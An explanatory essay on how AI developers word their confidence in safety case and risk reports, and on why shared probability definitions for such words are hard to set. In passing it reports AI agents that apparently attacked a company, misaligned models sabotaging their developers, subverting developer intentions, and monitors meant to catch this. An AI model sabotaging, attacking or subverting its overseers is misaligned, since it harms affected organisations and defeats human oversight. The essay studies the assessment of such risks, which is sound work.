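# Standardising the Meaning of Confidence Words in AI Safety Case Reports

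## Safety cases and the reports that present them

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Operators in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil have written safety cases for decades, and developers of the most capable AI models have been adopting them since 2024. A safety case report is a document in which a developer presents or summarises its safety case for decision-makers, reviewers or the public. Some AI developers now publish similar documents called "risk reports".

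In these reports, AI developers state their conclusions in words, such as "high confidence" that a model lacks some dangerous ability, or a harm that is "unlikely", or a risk that is "very low". Developers have not agreed which probabilities such words stand for, so a reader comparing two companies' reports cannot tell whether "high confidence" is a stronger claim in one than in the other. One possible remedy is a defined scale, a published list that assigns each word a range of probabilities. Whether a scale would help depends a good deal on how safety cases work and where the words appear in them.

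### One case, from the top down

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (a government body, since renamed the AI Security Institute) gave an example about cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took part of that example and added invented details to study how much confidence such an argument can support. It is an "inability" argument, in which the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to do the harm, not that safeguards would stop a capable model from doing it. In outline, the argument is as follows.

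- Top-level claim: deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Sub-claim on conventional attacks: the system would not make attackers who use known methods more capable in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
    - Evidence: the model's results on test tasks.
  - Sub-claim on novel attacks: the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.
    - Evidence: a successful test of the procedure for taking the model offline, and the record of losses from past attacks.

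The top-level claim is the conclusion that the whole case is meant to support. Sub-claims are narrower statements that together are meant to establish it, and evidence is the data at the bottom of each branch of the argument. For tests of a model's abilities, a developer using the template starts with risk models, which are accounts of how an attacker might do damage with the model's help. The developer uses these to derive proxy tasks, which a tester can run in place of the real attack. The developer then sets the test conditions and connects the results to the claim.

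The branch on novel attacks is harder to support, because nobody can test a model on an attack that hasn't been invented yet. Barrett and colleagues focus instead on limiting the damage. One of their supporting claims is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. This claim rests on others about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency protocol. Even if all of those are true, the seven-day figure follows only if the activities run one after another with no delay between them, so the case must include that assumption as a separate claim. Another supporting claim is that a new AI-enabled attack would not cause more than $1 billion of harm within the seven days. The evidence is that no past attack (in the illustration) cost that much in the week after detection, and the step from past attacks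 to AI-enabled ones needs its own justification.

A defeater is a specific doubt that would weaken or overturn the case if it were upheld. The evidence for the emergency protocol is a successful test, which counts only if the test resembled real conditions. Barrett and colleagues challenge this condition with a defeater, evidence that people would not follow the protocol under pressure. Evidence that a real shutdown once took a month would be a rebutting defeater, because it would directly contradict the seven-day claim. Other defeaters undermine the evidence, as poor records of the test would. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim without contradicting either, for instance by showing that a good test result has little bearing on how fast a real shutdown would go.

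The wording in this example is also inconsistent. The sub-claim is that the system poses "no risk" of novel attacks, but the claims beneath it would at best establish that the loss stays under $1 billion. Barrett and colleagues point out that their fragment considers only monetary harm, and they do not present it as a strong argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make the more basic criticism that the original template attaches evidence to the "no risk" claim without an argument explaining why the evidence is enough. A reader who sees only the top two levels of the case could not notice either problem.

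### Where the practice comes from

Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to set design rules and treat a system that met them as safe. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recount how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because a company could follow every rule without examining the safety of its system as a whole. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe and puts the burden on the company to argue otherwise.

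Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Risktec's *Regulatory reform*, a consultancy's account, connects it with the Nuclear Installations Act of that year and attributes the wider spread to the industrial accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976, and to the legislation that followed. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases later, after the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded and burned on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, quote the first, which was that regulation should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Britain did this through regulations in 1992, as HSE, the safety regulator, recorded in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore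 Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). The offshore system included quantitative risk assessment from the beginning. In *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*, Pape (1992), an HSE official, described how Cullen's advice on the method entered the rules and guidance, and discussed the method's uncertainties.

The standard cautionary example is the loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan in September 2006. Leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe and the aircraft caught fire in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a judge's address to the nuclear industry, starts from that accident. Critics say that safety cases can give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. Feakins and colleagues call a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety".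 Buhl and colleagues found little empirical research on whether safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective.

The idea reached frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in 2024. That year, researchers published the first general proposals, the UK institute made safety cases a research programme, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind added them to their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies for managing risk from new models. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), calls for an "affirmative case" that the company has reduced risks from models with misaligned goals "to acceptable levels". OpenAI followed in September 2026, two months after it found that its agents had probably attacked the company Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be a condition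 of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In the older industries, a safety case covers a system from its design until it goes out of service. AI developers mostly wait until the model exists, then argue that tests have found nothing bad enough to stop its release. OpenAI's guidelines meet part of this objection because they apply during training, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that they leave out deployment, both inside the company and to the public.

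### Who writes, who reviews, who decides

Buhl and colleagues describe three steps. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and it goes to a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. A regulator sometimes both checks the case and makes the decision. Under the British offshore regulations, an operator could not lawfully go ahead until the regulator had formally accepted its case.

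For frontier AI, the decision has so far stayed mostly inside the company. OpenAI's guidelines are the most detailed arrangement on record, and 卜 describes the steps in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A member of another team writes a dissent after looking for flaws in the safety case, and includes an independent assessment of the risk. The training team must respond to it. The case then goes to the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is sound.

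Outsiders play a smaller part. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of what the company's chief executive had promised, and reports that one of the four, Apollo Research, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims. Two of the claims are that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any such subversion. Both read very much like sub-claims in a safety case, but neither contains a confidence word, so Apollo will have to choose its own words for how confident it is in each.

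Barrett and colleagues expect that the executives who decide on deployment may have a limited technical background, and they recommend showing confidence visually where possible. Such executives will probably rely on the summary, where a single word may have to stand for the whole tree of claims.

### What the report contains, and where the words enter

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components. The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. In their sketch, the scope allows for a year of expected improvement in what users can get out of the model, and the developer must write a new case once that allowance runs out. The objectives state what "safe enough" means. The arguments are the hierarchy of claims, and here the developer explains how confident it is in each claim and in the conclusion that the system meets the objectives. The evidence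 includes test results, reports from outside testers who tried to break the system, and an account of how the developer produced all of it.

A developer can quantify its safety objectives without quantifying its confidence that it has met them. Buhl and colleagues, purely as an illustration, define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. If a developer then writes "we have high confidence that the risk is below one in ten million", the reader still has to guess how much confidence "high" means.

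Confidence words therefore appear at several levels of a report. In the cyber example, the developer might attach "high confidence" to the top-level claim that deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk, "very high" to the sub-claim on conventional attacks, where there are test results, and a weaker term to the sub-claim on novel attacks. The reviewer then adds a verdict, perhaps that the conclusion is "well supported" or that some residual risk is "low". The developer and the reviewer use these words to answer different questions, and the reviewer need not mean the same thing by "low" as the developer does.

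In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its new requirements, which include safety cases, "give us greater confidence to safely move forward". "Greater confidence" indicates an increase, but not its size or the resulting level. The statement would be true if OpenAI's confidence had risen from 60% to 70% or from 98% to 99%, and those are very different positions from which to train a powerful model. This is a blog post describing a process, and the top-level claim of a formal safety case should be more precise, but much of the public also encounters a developer's safety claims in posts like this.

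### The argument for a shared definition

The proposal to standardise these words rests on four premises:

1. Readers take different probabilities from the same word.
2. A published definition narrows the difference.
3. Developers can place their claims on the defined scale.
4. They will do so truthfully.

If all four hold, readers can compare "high confidence" from one developer with "high confidence" from another, and a regulator could require a given level before a model's release. The proposal depends on all four. A definition would achieve nothing if readers already agreed on what the words mean, or if they kept using their private meanings after reading it. These are questions about how people read, and experiments can settle them to a fair degree.

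A developer that defines "high confidence" as 90% or more still needs a basis, drawn from what it knows about the AI system, for placing a claim at 90% rather than 70%. Barrett and colleagues found numerical confidence hard to establish even for a small fragment of the cyber case. They also knew of no standard guidelines on how frontier developers should assess confidence, and recommended that someone write them. Such guidelines would cover the method behind a judgement, which a scale that only defines the word for the result does not. Two developers could use the same scale and arrive at "90%" by methods so different that the figures would not be comparable.

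Something similar has already happened with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. In late 2026 OpenAI called for shared safety standards under which companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the company favoured perplexity as a basis for setting those levels. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published. A degree of confidence leaves more room for two honest teams to differ, because it is a judgement rather than a calculated score.

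Truthfulness matters more once confidence words have definitions. A vague "high confidence" commits a developer to very little, and a wary reader can discount it. If the phrase is defined as "at least 90%", it looks like a measurement, so a developer that chose the phrase first and found the reasons afterwards would mislead readers more effectively. But reviewers can dispute a defined claim, and over enough cases they can check whether claims made at 90% turn out true about nine times in ten. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That body would be an obvious publisher for the definitions, though its founders would also be the companies whose claims the definitions are meant to constrain.

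## Three things "high confidence" can mean

Before anyone can attach a number to "high confidence", they have to settle what the number would measure. A developer that writes the phrase in a safety case report could mean any of these:

- The claim is probably true. This is likelihood, the probability that a stated claim is true or that a stated event happens.
- A lot of good evidence stands behind the judgement. This is strength of evidence, and it can be high whatever probability the judgement gives.
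- A statistical calculation on test results produced an upper limit on the failure rate, at a stated confidence level such as 95%.

In everyday use the three meanings usually apply together, because people mostly gather evidence for claims they already believe, and statistical testing is one way of gathering it. But in ordinary safety work there are cases where only some of them apply.

### Likelihood and strength of evidence

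If an engineer has weighed and measured a coin and flipped it 1,000 times, getting 500 heads, the evidence about the coin is very strong, and the probability that the next flip lands heads is 50%. An assessor who uses "high confidence" to mean strong evidence could fairly claim it for the 50% figure, while one who uses it to mean high likelihood could not claim it for heads.

A coin from a stranger's pocket that nobody has examined also has a 50% probability of heads, because there is no reason to favour either side. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, an assessor who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely would put the probability of another head at about 50.5% for the tested coin and about 92% for the stranger's. A board therefore needs to know how strong the evidence is, as well as the probability, to judge how far another month of testing might shift the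 answer.

A claim can also be very probable when the evidence offered for it is weak. As Barrett and colleagues point out, a probability that is high after a test may have been high before it. Suppose one developer thinks it 95% likely that a small model can't write a new kind of malware, runs a test, and raises its estimate to 96%. Another starts at 30% and reaches 90% after a much more demanding test. The first developer's claim is more probable, but its test contributed almost nothing. One measure Barrett and colleagues discuss subtracts the probability before the evidence from the probability after it, which gives 0.01 in the first case and 0.60 in the second.

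Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use a different measure for the same purpose. They divide the probability of the test result if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false, and take the logarithm. If testers gave the model so little time that it would have failed whether or not it had the ability, the ratio is close to 1, its logarithm is close to zero, and the failure is almost no evidence that the model lacks the ability. Bloomfield and Rushby use such measures to decide whether evidence is worth admitting, then state confidence as a plain probability that the claim is true. They call this probability a subjective judgement, which test data can inform but which is not a measurement.

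Neither measure covers everything people mean by strong evidence. For the tested coin, 1,000 flips leave the probability of heads unchanged, so both measures are zero for the claim that the next flip will be heads, even though the evidence is excellent. Intelligence agencies and the UN's climate panel avoid some of this problem by rating likelihood and confidence separately. Safety engineering has no settled practice of doing this. Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence as a probability, whereas *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) quotes an international standard that defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence", which emphasises the evidence.

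### What a 95% upper bound means

The statistical sense is the most precise of the three and probably the easiest to misread. It comes up whenever testers run a system many times and see no failures, which does not mean that the risk is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for reporting operations without complications. If none of n patients has complications, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

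The rule takes three lines to derive. Let p be the true probability of failure in one trial. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small

So 3,000 clean trials support the statement "below 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence". Supporting the same limit at a higher confidence level takes more clean trials. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives 4,602 for 99%.

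The calculation rests on assumptions that testers can easily break:

- The trials are independent. If 3,000 test prompts are really 30 prompts with the wording changed, the tester may have something closer to 30 trials, and the bound is nearer 1 in 10 than 1 in 1,000.
- The trials come from real use, so that each situation turns up in testing as often as it will in service. An attacker who hunts for the one input that works is not sampling at random from ordinary use.
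- The tester recognises every failure. If the grader misses half of them, a clean record of 3,000 supports only "below 1 in 500".

Even when all of these hold, the 95% is a property of the method. If many testers applied it to many systems, at least 95% of the testers would get a limit at or above the true failure rate. Any particular limit does not necessarily have a 95% probability of being right, because that probability also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand.

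Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, illustrate the gap with a medical example. A contrast agent that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacts. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on the new agent's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. But radiologists would already have some idea of the risk. Suppose a doctor expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and was 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%. Winkler and colleagues calculate that, after these results, the doctor should be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%. The same data yield "95%" limits that differ by a factor of about sixteen. Trying to start from no opinion doesn't solve the problem, because statisticians have several standard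 ways of representing ignorance. With no events to count, Winkler and colleagues found that the answers depended heavily on which one they picked.

Prior knowledge can also make a claim less probable than its stated confidence level. Suppose that of 100 earlier models built the same way, 99 failed about once in 800 uses and one failed about once in 10,000. A new model built that way passes 3,000 trials without a failure. The tester can correctly report "below 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence". But an assessor who accounts for the earlier models will find only about a 24% probability that the new model is the safer kind. Most models built this way would be unlikely to pass all 3,000 trials, but the safer kind is even rarer than such a pass.

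A confidence level also doesn't measure the strength of evidence, and a reader learns very little from it without the failure-rate limit it applies to. Thirty trials without a failure and 3,000 trials without a failure both support a 95% statement, but the extra evidence lowers the limit from roughly 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. A developer can also choose a different level after the trials. The same 3,000 trials support "below 1 in 1,000" at 95%, "below 1 in 650" at 99%, or "below 1 in 3,000" at 63%.

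Upper bounds also cause problems when analysts use them in other calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The 3/n bound on the false-alarm rate looked cautious, but it overstated false alarms and so made her real illness look less likely. It implied only about a 2% chance that she had the disorder, compared with about 5% using a best estimate of the rate. A developer could make the same mistake with a monitor that watches a model for signs of sabotage, because a pessimistic false-alarm rate would make each alarm easier to dismiss. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such bounds, and that comparing options by the 3/n bound can produce incoherent assessments.

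### Probability inside the claim, confidence in the argument

Many safety claims already contain a probability, so adding a confidence word introduces a second layer of uncertainty. Barrett and colleagues explain this with a weather forecaster who predicts that tomorrow will be sunny all day. In the past, one in twenty such forecasts has been wrong. The forecaster might then say that tomorrow will probably be sunny and that they are 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, and Barrett and colleagues want readers to distinguish it from any probability in the forecast itself.

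The example would be clearer if the forecast had a number in it. Being 95% confident in a forecast of "sunny" amounts to giving sun a 95% probability. If the forecast is "a 70% chance of rain", the 70% is part of the claim, and whether the forecaster's 70% is reliable is a separate question.

Safety engineers call the first kind of number internal and the second external. Barrett and colleagues give a template for a claim with an internal number: the probability of cyber misuse causing more than a set amount of harm is no more than Z%. External confidence is the probability that the argument for this claim is sound. Developers can trade a stronger claim for more external confidence, or the reverse. "The system poses no cyber risk" is a very strong claim, so any honest assessor will have limited confidence in it. "The probability of serious harm is at most 1%" is weaker and easier to support.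 Two reports could therefore use "high confidence" with equal justification even though one makes a much weaker claim.

In some industries, a developer can take an indirect route by following a standard that specifies how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no such standard. Even where standards exist, they may not state the required level of confidence. Bishop and colleagues observed that IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronics, sets levels for failure probability without specifying how confident anyone should be that a system has reached them.

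The licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s showed the same gap. The software in the main protection system was originally required to have a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10,000 each time the plant called on it. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the wider plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted the weaker figure. Later testing supported it. But Bishop and colleagues report that it was unclear how confident the assessor had been in the 1 in 1,000 figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be. Nobody had written down this external number, although everyone knew the internal one to within a factor of ten. A study group that met afterwards heard a suggestion that operators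 should show they were "as confident as reasonably practicable", to match the existing British rule that risk be as low as reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted this suggestion by 2011.

### How doubt about the claim can swamp the number in it

Barrett and colleagues say that belief in a system's safety depends on both numbers, but they leave open how to combine them. Bishop and colleagues had derived a worst-case answer in 2011. Their assessor will state only that, with probability 1 − x, the system's chance of failing on any one demand is at most y, so x is the assessor's doubt. Someone responsible for the wider plant then needs a single failure probability, and can get a safe one as follows.

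1. With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and the system fails with probability at most y. This contributes at most y(1 − x).
2. With probability x the claim is false. The assessor has not said how bad things are in that case, so the worst possibility is that the system fails every time. This contributes at most x.
3. The total is y(1 − x) + x, which equals x + y − xy.

If the assessor is 95% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, then x = 0.05 and y = 0.0001, and the total is 0.050095, or about 1 in 20. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. Strengthening the claim to 1 in a million at the same confidence leaves the total at about 1 in 20, because the total can never fall below x. An assessor who claims 1 in 10,000 would need 99.91% confidence to reach a total of 1 in 1,000. Combining many uncertain sub-claims makes that level of confidence even harder to reach.

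Systems whose safety claims turn out wrong do not usually fail every time. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) therefore replace the assumption of certain failure with the worst failure rate the assessor considers believable. They take a claimed failure rate of one in a billion, held with 99% confidence, and suppose that if the claim is wrong the true rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The result is about 1 in 100,000, which is much lower than the 1 in 100 given by assuming certain failure but still ten thousand times the original claim.

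A record of operation without failures also helps, because it quickly rules out the worst possibilities. If an assessor starts with 99% confidence in a claim of 1 in 2,000, the usable worst-case figure in the 2011 calculations by Bishop and colleagues falls from about 1 in 95 to about 1 in 1,750 after only 50 failure-free demands. The figure cannot fall below the original claim unless the assessor also gives some probability to the system having no faults at all. Progress is slower when the claim is stricter and the confidence lower. In the 2024 paper, an assessor with 80% confidence in 1 in 100,000 needs 1,000 accident-free missions before relying on even 1 in 10,000. Gaining confidence this way is uncomfortable when even one occurrence of the harm would be intolerable.

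Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same reasoning to global catastrophes. They argue that when a report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion, that figure is conditional on the report's argument being sound. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

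Ord and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that extra uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it. They reply that this is true for moderate risks, but when the stated probability is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. The second is that every argument might be flawed, so the doubt can never go away. They accept this, but point out that two independent arguments are less likely to both fail than one is to fail alone.

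The size of x in practice is an empirical question. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, writes that the expensive analyses behind very low accident probabilities "are so often wrong". AI safety cases are newer and cover systems that are less well understood, so it would be surprising if they were much more reliable. So when a developer claims high confidence that a risk is below one in ten million, most of the information is in the words "high confidence".

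### What a statement must fix

Even if reports agree on one sense of "high confidence" and assign it a number, two claims may not be comparable, because they may be about different things. Each claim has to specify at least four things.

- The event. "Catastrophic cyberattack" could mean $100 million of damage or $100 billion, so the statement needs a figure, such as the amount of money or number of lives in Barrett and colleagues' template.
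- The models and uses covered. A safety case holds only for "a given application in a given environment", in the words of a British defence standard that AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, quotes. For an AI model, the statement has to specify which versions it covers, with which safeguards and tools, and whether it extends to use inside the company, to modified copies or to stolen ones.
- The time span, or the number of uses. A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per use means about 100 failures in a million uses. Doubt about the claim behaves differently, because the claim is either right or wrong for all the uses together. Bishop and colleagues warn against simply compounding their worst-case figure over many demands. In the example above, compounding 1 in 20 over 1,000 demands would make a failure practically certain, while the assessor's stated beliefs imply a chance of at most 14%.
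- Whether the risk is absolute or additional to what already exists. If the old contrast agent harms 15 patients in 10,000 and a new one harms 16, the absolute risk of the new agent is 16 in 10,000 and the additional risk is 1 in 10,000.

AI safety cases can easily mix absolute and additional risk. In the cyber case, the sub-claim on conventional attacks is about "uplift", the extra ability an attacker gets from the model, while the "no risk" sub-claim on novel attacks is about absolute risk. Barrett and colleagues also warn that "uplift" can have a stricter meaning near the top of a case than in the claims that support it.

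### The same sentence from two developers

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each publish this sentence: "We have high confidence that our model will not enable a catastrophic cyberattack." Both define a catastrophic attack as one that causes more than $1 billion of damage. They mean the following by this sentence.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of "high confidence" | A 99% probability that no such attack happens | A 95% upper bound from 3,000 simulated attempts, none successful |
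| Number | At most 1% | Below 1 in 1,000 per attempt |
| Models and uses | All versions, including modified copies | The company's own app, with safeguards on |
| Time span | One year | Three months, until the next model |
| Type of risk | Additional | Absolute |

Birch expects about 50 serious attempts in its three months. At 1 in 1,000 per attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5%. Over a year, the period Alder chose, there would be 200 attempts and the chance would be about 18%. If 1 in 2,000 attempts would succeed without the model, the chance of at least one success in the year would be about 10% without it, so the additional risk is about 9 percentage points. Alder's additional risk, measured the same way, is at most 1 percentage point.

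Even this comparison is generous to Birch, because its tests do not cover modified copies, and no calculation can make up for that. The comparison also does not show that Birch's model is more dangerous than Alder's. Birch's figure is an upper limit that could not be any lower with so few trials, so its model could still be perfectly safe. Alder's figure is a judgement that might be overconfident.

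A rule that "high confidence" means 95% or more would not have detected any of this. Alder's figure is 99% and Birch's is 95%, so both could keep publishing the same sentence.

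## The words developers and reviewers use now

Alder and Birch had numbers behind their sentence, but Anthropic states its conclusions in words such as "very low", "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". It has published ratings of the risk from its Claude models since October 2025, and has used the same few words for several generations of model. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed many of these risk reports. Readers can therefore check whether a word's meaning changes with the model, the evidence or the reviewer.

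### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation could, without anyone telling it to, tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later disaster more likely. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic gave the same explanation in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, citing "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

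Being less certain about a risk is different from thinking it is larger, but it can lead to a higher estimate. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 if the company understands its models well, and at 1 in 100 if it doesn't. If the assessor sees a 1% chance that the company doesn't understand its models well, the overall chance of a catastrophe is about 1 in 5,000. If the incidents raise that 1% to 10%, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 920, even though neither of the original estimates has changed. Ord and colleagues made the same point about probabilities close to zero, which extra uncertainty mostly raises.

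So Anthropic could reasonably have raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of uncertainty alone. But another assessor with the same information might have kept "very low" as a best estimate and added that the evidence for it had weakened. The word "low" doesn't distinguish between these positions because it covers both likelihood and strength of evidence. The difference would matter at the next report, because if the change was mostly about evidence, a good round of testing could bring the rating back to "very low" without any change to the models.

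The models also changed between the two ratings. The August rating covers models as of 15 July 2026, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model that Anthropic called "Model 2" and did not plan to release. The category may have changed too. The corresponding section is titled "Sabotage" in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February and "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" in the August report. Someone who sees only "very low" followed by "low" can't tell how much of the difference came from the incidents, how much from the more capable models and how much, if any, from a redrawn category.

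### What "very low" had covered until then

Anthropic had mixed up the same two words earlier that summer. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, it rated alignment risk as "low" in the executive summary but "very low" in the detailed section. A reader of the summary would have had little reason to suspect a mistake, since "low" is a believable rating for a new model. Anthropic (2026) corrected this small error on 25 June and recorded the change in the same list as a broken hyperlink. Less than two months later, a change between those two words was the main news in its risk report.

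The risk had also risen while the word for it stayed the same. In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It added in the next sentence that it would need to speed up its work on mitigations "if we are to keep risks low". Describing the risk as "very low" and then aiming to keep it "low" suggests that Anthropic was not using the two terms as separate grades there.

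A defined scale would have made that distinction clear, but it could also have hidden the increase. If "very low" meant anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the risk could grow a hundredfold and still be rated "very low". A standard that let developers publish only the approved term would also have removed the words "but higher than for previous models", which were the most useful part of the sentence.

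By February 2026 Anthropic had used "very low" in two reports. One was a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic argued that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, imposed stricter requirements on models above a certain level of capability, but it was hard to judge whether a model had reached that level. Anthropic therefore committed to writing such reports for all its future frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. The report still had to end with a subjective judgement about the size of the risk.

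The series began with a pilot on 28 October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions that would "substantially contribute to later catastrophic outcomes". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) restated this as "very low but not negligible". Dropping "fully" arguably makes the risk sound a little larger. Anthropic's phrase gives the risk a lower limit as well as an upper one, because decision-makers can ignore a negligible risk and Anthropic was telling them not to ignore this one. Anthropic did not put a figure on either limit.

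"Substantially contribute" is also vague. A model that quietly altered the result of one safety experiment might make a disaster years later slightly more likely, and assessors could disagree about whether that counts. The pilot was more precise about its date and models. Anthropic (2025) focused on the risk as of early summer 2025, using evidence mostly from before 20 August. METR described the subject as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, with an extension to future models within a specified scope.

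### Can a reader multiply the words?

The August 2026 report is more ambitious than a single rating. In its section on misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August breaks the argument into eight numbered claims, several of them with sub-claims, and most of the claims include a confidence word. Claim 3 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". "Pervasive" means that the misalignment would affect the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations. Four sub-claims support it:

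- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely".
- Experience with deliberately training models to misbehave suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely".
- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training of these particular models produced it.
- It is "unlikely" given the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, its tests for unintended goals and behaviour.

The order of the words is clear enough, and the conclusion is stronger than any of the sub-claims. That is reasonable in principle, since several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. But how strong? Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means a 20% probability and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. The tempting calculation is to multiply all four:

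0.20 × 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

This is wrong, because the sub-claims do not describe four separate events that would all have to happen. They are four estimates of the probability of the same event. If an assessor started from even odds, and each estimate reflected a separate piece of evidence, the correct method would be to multiply the odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 35% is odds of 7 to 13:

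1/4 × 7/13 × 7/13 × 1/4 ≈ 0.018, which is a probability of about 1.8%

That result holds only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and they probably overlap. A clean record from earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, and the alignment assessment depends on much the same ability. In the extreme case where all four sub-claims rest on the same evidence, combining them adds nothing and the probability stays at about 20%. "Very unlikely" could therefore mean anything from about 2% to 20%, even though the reader knows exactly what "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" mean. A defined scale would specify the probability attached to each sub-claim, but the developer would still have to explain how much the evidence overlaps.

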